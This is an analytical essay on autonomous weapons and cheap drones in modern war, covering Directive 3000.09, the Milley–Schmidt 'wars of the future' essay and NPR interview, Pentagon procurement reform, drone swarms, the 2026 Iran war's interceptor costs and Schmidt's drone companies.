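Russia's drone attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 shows what can go wrong with robotic weapons. According to *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026), the drones used AI to find their targets and were beyond their operators' control. Their makers had trained them to attack fuel canisters, some of which stood near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its flight path and exploded near three people running for shelter, killing all of them. Moffett calls the attack the first reported use of autonomous weapons against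 civilians. A pilot watching the video might have seen the people running and turned the drone away, although the immediate fault was in navigation and piloted drones can also miss.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Axios' report of the July event wrongly said that "U.S. policy requires a human to pull the trigger." The policy is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a directive first signed in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. Even the 2012 version covered weapons that choose and attack targets with no further human action, as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. The directive sets conditions for building and using such weapons, which would make no sense if a person had to fire every shot.

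The main condition is that designers let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Department of Defense, the people who authorise or operate the weapon must also follow the law of war and the rules of engagement, and the weapon must have been shown to work under realistic conditions. Officials use a page-long flowchart to decide whether a weapon can be approved. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 version, said it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

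Suppose a commander knows that enemy radar trucks are hiding in an empty valley. She sends a drone to search it for one hour and destroy any radar truck it finds. The Pentagon could decide that she has used an appropriate level of judgment about the place, the time, the target and the risk to civilians, even though no human approves the particular strike. Schmidt's example on the May panel would qualify in the same way.

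The word "appropriate" is the weak point. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version makes clear what an appropriate level is or who will determine it. It also noted that the 2023 text replaced "shall" with "will", which sounds less like a legal duty. A Pentagon official, however, attributed the change to the department's style guide.

A Senate panel has since tried to fill the gap with a bill, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The bill would require that operators can supervise a weapon, intervene or stop it, and take manual control through fail-safes, and that the system keeps records of how it selected targets. It is hard to see how a drone could meet the first requirement after losing its link, unless its makers program it to abort. It would then lose the ability to continue without a link, which is what makes such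 drones valuable in Ukraine.

The directive's 2023 text may also no longer be in force. An update was pending in July 2026, when *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) called for clearer definitions. According to the technology firm Tech Jack Solutions, a presidential memorandum in June had ordered a new version within about 90 days, or by early September. The firm found signs of an update but could not tell whether they referred to the new version or an older one.

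Early in 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its tools for fully autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the White House ordered federal agencies to phase out its products, Defense One reports. A judge temporarily blocked both measures in late March. The Pentagon was unwilling to let a supplier rule out fully autonomous weapons, though the dispute doesn't prove that it planned to field them with Anthropic's software.

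### Kendall's case for letting the AI act

Frank Kendall, secretary of the Air Force from 2021 to 2025, tends toward the opposite view from Milley's. "Let the AI do it," he said at a Mitchell Institute discussion in July 2026, arguing that machines can sometimes outperform human operators (Stassis 2026, *‘Let the AI do it’*). In the subtitle of his newly published book, *Lethal Autonomy*, he called such autonomy the future of warfare "whether we like it or not". He warns that the United States could fall behind without a significant transformation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Unmanned tanks, planes, battleships, and more*.

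If Kendall is right about performance, keeping a person in control carries a risk that Milley's preference doesn't account for. A slower or less accurate human could lose the fight, or hit the wrong target when the machine would have hit the right one. Human judgment has too poor a record to be treated as the safe default. Even Ramos (2026), who argues for keeping human judgment, draws on a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan and names the paper after a human mistake, *We Shot the Wrong People*.

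Kendall was once a vice president at the weapons maker Raytheon and sat on the board of the defense contractor Leidos, but he has also worked unpaid as a human rights lawyer, according to his publisher, Simon & Schuster. He says operators will learn to trust uncrewed combat aircraft through simulations and exercises, Stassis (2026) reports in *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*.

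Simulation suits some tasks much better than others. Engineers can simulate thousands of air battles and count who wins. It is harder to score an AI's judgment of whether a man on a roof is a spotter or is mending his aerial, and a simulator contains only the confusing situations its designers thought of. The case for letting AI act is therefore strongest against aircraft, missiles and ships in open water, and weakest in the crowded cities where Milley expects the next wars. Directive 3000.09 would already allow the Pentagon to treat these cases differently, since it can judge each weapon by its purpose.

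## The August 2024 interview with Eric Schmidt on drones and Pentagon buying

Milley's forecast of a partly robotic military drew heavily on the war in Ukraine, but in February 2024 he listed drones third among that war's lessons. He was speaking in a webinar for the Association of the US Army, which had advertised it as a look at the Army's next decade. According to The Washington Times (2024), his first lesson was that Russia had invaded a people who grew up free and who passed intelligence to their own army from every occupied town. His second was that Ukrainian commanders told local leaders what to achieve and let them decide how, as American trainers had taught them to do. His third was that drones were having "a very significant effect" and deserved "tremendous study".

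Mark Milley and Eric Schmidt published their essay in *Foreign Affairs* on 5 August 2024 and discussed it with the radio host Mary Louise Kelly on 26 August. Milley, who had called for study six months earlier, now told her that the United States needed to "put the pedal to the metal", according to NPR's transcript, *Why the US isn't ready for the wars of the future*.

In *America Isn’t Ready for the Wars of the Future*, Milley and Schmidt (2024) predict that autonomous weapons and algorithms will dominate future wars, and call for the military to change how it buys, organises and trains. Because both men signed the essay, it is a poor guide to where they differ. The interview is a better guide because its transcript labels the speakers.

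### Milley's order of reform

Milley told Kelly that the last fundamental change in the character of war came in the 1930s, with "the airplane, the radio and mechanization". He had been more careful in the Carter speech, where he said that the combination of these technologies was new. He told Kelly that today's change was "not here in full yet", and that Gaza and Ukraine were showing "some movie trailers, if you will, of future warfare".

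The war in Ukraine can be a misleading guide to a war over Taiwan. Small drones in Ukraine often have only a few miles of land to cross, whereas a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would cross about 100 miles of sea. Milley and Schmidt accept this in the essay and write that Taiwan's defenders would need aerial drones with longer flight times, underwater drones and mobile sea mines.

Milley then laid out a sequence for reform. Leaders first have to understand that a fundamental change is happening. They then write an operational concept, a description of how the force intends to fight, and use it to work out what the future force must be able to do. After that they change procurement, training and the way they develop leaders.

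The order matters because the concept determines what is worth buying. Suppose the concept is for small teams to hide on islands and stop an invasion fleet 80 miles away. The teams need drones that fly at least that far, work without satellite navigation and fit on a truck. A purchasing office with no concept might buy 10,000 excellent drones that can't reach the fleet because their range is only five miles.

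### Schmidt's engineering case

Schmidt supplied nearly all the detail on procurement. When Kelly asked how the Pentagon could keep up if programmes took 15 years, Milley said the system needed a complete overhaul and that "Eric is an expert on all of that".

Schmidt complained that Pentagon procurement suits weapons that take 15 years, while Ukrainians innovate every three to six weeks. He wanted the Pentagon to work like a software company, which releases a minimum viable product (the simplest version that does something useful), watches how it fails and keeps improving it.

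Schmidt has given different figures for how long Pentagon procurement takes. The essay refers to ten-year procurement cycles. In the May 2025 Milken Institute talk *The Future of Warfare*, he said a new weapon typically takes about 16 years, though the stages he listed add up to only 10 to 12. The gap is very large by any of these figures.

| Length of programme | Six-week cycles | Three-week cycles |
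|---|---|---|
| 10 years (essay) | 87 | 173 |
| 15 years (Schmidt on NPR) | 130 | 260 |
| 16 years (Schmidt, May 2025) | 139 | 277 |

Even if nine in ten changes failed, a Ukrainian workshop would make 13 to 26 useful improvements during one 15-year American programme. The comparison is somewhat unfair because it sets the 15 years needed to create a new weapon against the three to six weeks needed to modify one. American aircraft also get new software while in service. A fairer test would compare how long each country takes to fix the same fault, such as a radio that the enemy has learned to jam.

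Cheap drones suit this method because failure costs little. Suppose a Russian jammer blocks the frequency a drone uses. A workshop fits a different radio to 20 of its $500 drones and sends them out the next day. If 12 get through instead of 2, the new radio becomes standard. If not, the workshop has lost $10,000 and tries something else.

Nobody can build a submarine that way, because each one costs billions of dollars, takes years to build and carries more than a hundred people. The hull has to withstand the pressure at depth, and the boat's weight has to balance the water it displaces, so a heavier pump can force designers to move other equipment. The navy can't risk losing submarines to discover design mistakes, so it has to find most of them on land, which is part of why construction takes so long. It can still update sonar software quickly on a finished submarine. Schmidt's case is strong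 for drones and software, but much weaker for a submarine's hull and reactor.

He also overstated the legal obstacle when he told Kelly that contractors don't improve weapons week by week because "it's illegal". In May 2025 he himself described a legal way around the normal process, called other transaction authority, which lets the Pentagon sign more flexible agreements. He made a better point then, that few people in the services have a reason to use such routes.

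Milley answered Schmidt's account of procurement with "Agree", but his own sequence doesn't fit Schmidt's method very well. If understanding the change, writing the concept and defining the force took two years each, buying would begin after six years, or 52 to 104 rounds of Ukrainian redesign. The obvious compromise, which neither man spelled out on air, is to write a rough concept, buy a few drones, let soldiers try them, and rewrite the concept.

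### The 5% to 10% proposal

Schmidt also told Kelly that Google had set aside 10% of its budget for projects unrelated to its main business. He asked why the military did not have 5% or 10% of its budget to do "things that are completely new".

Milley said this would be "great" but "a very difficult sell", because Congress, the White House, the Pentagon and industry would all have to cooperate. On a 2024 defence budget of roughly $850 billion, the proposal comes to between $42 billion and $85 billion a year. Google's managers could move that share of their company's money themselves, but the Pentagon would need approval from Congress. Its members would be giving up control over a huge sum without knowing what it would buy, and perhaps taking it from factories in their districts.

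The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency already funds speculative research for the military on a smaller scale. It spends about $4 billion a year, or half of one per cent of the defense budget, so Schmidt was asking for ten to twenty times as much.

### Drone swarms, and the drones Ukraine uses

On NPR, Milley talked about AI-driven drones in the air, on the ground and at sea, but he did not mention swarms. Schmidt asked how the United States would deal with "a thousand cheap drones" over one of its bases. The claims about swarms come from the essay, where Milley and Schmidt write that states could send swarms in which some drones watch and others attack, without worrying about losses. They write that these swarms could overwhelm air defences built to shoot at far fewer objects.

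The first of two effects here is saturation, which requires only a large number of drones. If a base has 100 interceptors and 150 drones arrive, at least 50 get through, even if the drones don't coordinate.

The second is coordination, which makes a group of drones a swarm. If ten drones attack ten trucks and each picks a truck at random, they will hit about 6.5 trucks on average, because some will pick the same one. If the drones can share their target choices, they can hit all ten, and if the defenders shoot one down, another can take over its target. Coordination makes the drones about 50% more effective in this example, but it depends on communication that an enemy can jam.

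The essay credits Israel with using the first true swarm, in Gaza in 2021, when drones shared information through an AI system and decided collectively where to go. But its main evidence for the power of cheap drones comes from Ukraine, where most drones don't work like this. Schmidt said in May 2025 that Ukraine aimed to build 10 million drones that year, and that the vast majority were first-person-view drones, which he called "not very sophisticated". A pilot steers each one separately by watching video from its camera, so even thousands flying at once are not a swarm in the essay's sense.

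These drones are still extremely effective. According to the essay, a simple one costs $500, and ten can immobilise a $10 million Russian tank, which costs 2,000 times as much as the drones. If jamming stopped nine in ten, the attackers would need 100 drones costing $50,000, and the tank would still cost 200 times as much. By 2026, drones accounted for nearly 90% of Russian front-line casualties, according to *The Future of War*, a podcast episode from the British defence think tank RUSI. The war in Ukraine therefore provides strong evidence that cheap drones matter, but much less evidence about swarms.

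Autonomy has also turned out to be harder than Schmidt expected. On NPR he had asked why anyone would want a weapon "tied to a person". Nine months later he told the Milken Institute audience that he used to think drones that could find and hit a target with AI would be good enough, but "it isn't". Targets move while a drone is flying towards them, the targeting is imperfect, and people want to see what they are attacking. Ukrainian units also need video because they compete for points and have to prove their kills. Schmidt had not understood how much radio links would matter.

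This is a significant correction from the man who made the engineering case, though he still expected automation to spread. Software has improved since, and some drones now finish an attack after losing their link to the pilot, as General Caine has said. But flying the last stretch towards a target the pilot chose is much easier than searching for a target alone, and neither task requires coordinating with other drones.

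### Schmidt's drone business

Schmidt makes and sells the kind of weapon he was recommending. *Pentagon Backs AI Counter-Drone Startup with $500 Million Deal* (Magill, 2026) reports that he secretly launched a drone company called White Stork in 2023. It became Project Eagle in 2024 and Perennial Autonomy in 2026. NPR introduced him only as the former head of Google. The essay disclosed that he was "a longtime investor in defense technology companies", but not that he had started a drone maker.

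The essay recommends that the Pentagon give far more of its contracts to newer companies, and says traditional defence firms are unlikely to design the next small, cheap drones. Schmidt stood to gain from both claims. In 2025 another of his companies, Swift Beat, agreed to supply Ukraine with hundreds of thousands of drones at cost, according to The Decoder's *Ex-Google boss Schmidt signs a deal*. In May 2026 the War Department, as the Pentagon now calls itself, announced a three-year contract with Perennial worth up to $500 million. Milley has a looser link to the industry through JPMorgan, the bank he advises, which publishes research on the industry, including *An Era of Global Rearmament and the U.S. Defense Industrial Base*.

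Schmidt could still be right. He has watched his products succeed and fail in a war, which is probably why he could explain so precisely how autonomous targeting failed. His evidence on engineering is more trustworthy than his advice on who the Pentagon should pay.

### Old objections and the Iran war

Two days after the essay appeared, the columnist Austin Bay complained in *Milley and Schmidt Consider Wars of the Future* (Bay, 2024) that its main theme wasn't new, since the United States had begun hunting terrorists with Predator drones more than two decades earlier. He is right about the date, but the Predator was expensive, and the United States flew few of them. The drones used in Ukraine were cheaper, which changed who could afford them and how many they could lose.

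Bay's other objections are stronger. He called the forecast that autonomous weapons would dominate future wars "a supposition". He noted that the US Air Force and Navy could destroy enemy air defences, which neither Russia nor Ukraine could do, so an American war might not look like theirs. He also expected new counter-drone weapons to emerge.

The 2026 war with Iran tested these arguments. American forces made more than 13,000 strikes, according to Foreign Affairs' *Losing the War of the Future* (2026), and dominated the skies with traditional airpower, as Bay would have predicted. But Iran launched over 4,400 drones and 2,200 missiles in the 39 days to 8 April. Iranian attacks destroyed or damaged at least eight US aircraft and hit several radars, and seven American service members died.

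Jets therefore remained essential, contrary to the essay's prediction that future wars would no longer be about who has the best jets. But they were not enough to stop an opponent with cheap weapons, which was the essay's more important claim. Iran did not need a sophisticated swarm either. Its 4,400 drones averaged about 113 a day, and Schmidt has described the Shahed, Iran's best-known attack drone, as "a very big dumb drone".

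The war also tested the essay's claim that defending against swarms will cost far more than attacking with them. In October 2026, *‘Noticeable shift in warfare’* (Simkins, 2026) put the cost of a PAC-3, an interceptor that Patriot batteries fire, at 114 times that of a Shahed. Schmidt's company sells a much cheaper interceptor, Merops, a small propeller-driven drone that costs about $15,000 and rams its target. If all 4,400 Iranian drones were Shaheds costing $35,000 each, they would cost $154 million in total. Using one interceptor on each would cost the defenders about $17.6 billion with PAC-3s or $66 million with Merops.

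| Hypothetical bill | Total |
|---|---|
| Iran's 4,400 drones | $154 million |
| PAC-3 interceptors | $17.6 billion |
| Merops interceptors | $66 million |

Defenders spend vastly more than Iran when they use Patriots, but less than half as much as Iran when they use Merops. Bay was right in this case that defences would adapt, and Schmidt, who co-wrote the essay, sold Merops. Magill reports that the Army had bought 13,000 Merops by April 2026 and begun deploying them in the Middle East.

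An interceptor's range and speed matter as well as its price. Merops has a range of only about 3 to 12 miles, so defenders need many launchers to cover a large area, and a drone flying at 175 mph cannot catch a ballistic missile. A $4 million interceptor is also good value if it saves a $500 million radar, provided the defenders don't run out of interceptors.

### What the 2025 and 2026 reforms changed

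The rules have moved towards what Schmidt wanted. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to favour commercial products and use other transaction authority more. In July 2025 Hegseth allowed commanders at colonel's rank to buy small drones themselves, and told the services to treat them as consumables, like ammunition, instead of durable property. That makes it easier for soldiers to crash drones in training and learn from it. In November he let new portfolio executives trade off cost, schedule and performance across related programmes.

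Merops shows how fast the Pentagon can now buy weapons, but it is weak evidence of how the reformed system works in peacetime. Schmidt founded the company behind it in 2023, and less than three years later the Army had bought thousands of interceptors. Private money and the war in Ukraine had driven much of the development before the Pentagon placed its order. The Army was also buying under the pressure of Iran's attacks. Schmidt said in May 2025 that a general had told him not to worry about procurement, because in a real war "all the rules go away".

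The $500 million contract sets a ceiling on purchases but doesn't commit the Pentagon to spend that much, and Janes (2026) reported in July that the Pentagon had yet to place an order under it. By then, officials had spent nine weeks of the year evaluating the Bumblebee V2, one of the drones the contract covers. That is quick by Pentagon standards, but Ukraine can complete up to three full cycles in the same time.

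Congress also mattered, as Milley had said it would. *Chairman Wicker Commends Pentagon for Accelerating Counter Drone Production with New Contract*, from Senator Wicker's office, traces the money to a $750 million appropriation for the task force that buys counter-drone weapons. Lawmakers funded a specific need, which is easier to win support for than Schmidt's fund for anything new.

The Pentagon later requested about $54 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in its 2027 budget, up from roughly $226 million, according to Inside Government Contracts (2026). That amount falls within Schmidt's 5% to 10% of the 2024 budget, although the Pentagon wants the money for autonomous warfare rather than for new ideas as they arise.

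David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, thinks the Pentagon is doing this in the wrong order. He and Isaac Flanagan argued that hardware without doctrine leads to waste, according to Small Wars Journal's *Petraeus* (2026). In a *Foreign Affairs* essay quoted by Hvylya, they warned that the result could be "autonomous trinkets instead of autonomous warfare". Livingstone (2026), in *US military needs ‘urgent revolutionary institutional change’ to prepare for modern war*, reported that by October Petraeus was praising the new Autonomous Warfare Command while calling for much more institutional change.

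This is close to Milley's argument that the concept should come before the buying. Ukraine is the counterexample, because it worked out how to fight with drones largely by using them. But Ukrainian units are at war, so they find out within days whether an idea works. A peacetime military that buys first gets much slower feedback, and could buy large numbers of drones that become obsolete before anyone has decided how to use them. Developing the concept first makes most sense in peacetime, as long as the concept stays short and soldiers can revise it.

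### Milley's appearances after August 2024

Public accounts of Milley's later talks add almost nothing about AI or drones. On 2 October 2024 he spoke at Princeton about the aftermath of the Afghanistan withdrawal and security in the Middle East, according to The Daily Princetonian (2024). A year later he opened Brown University's new school of international affairs with a speech on the world order and the US Constitution. The Brown Daily Herald's *Fmr. Joint Chiefs of Staff chairman assesses domestic, global orders* (2025) reports that he urged caution about deploying troops in American cities but mentions no remarks on military technology.

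These are news reports, not transcripts, and only notices are public for other events, so Milley may have said much more. The McCourt School of Public Policy does not describe what he told its students in February 2026. He also spoke at the Chicago Council on Global Affairs during a two-day forum on quantum technology that had AI on its programme. According to the notice for *Power and Principle*, his Tulane Book Festival conversation with the historian Anne Applebaum, he would give his views on the future of US defence.
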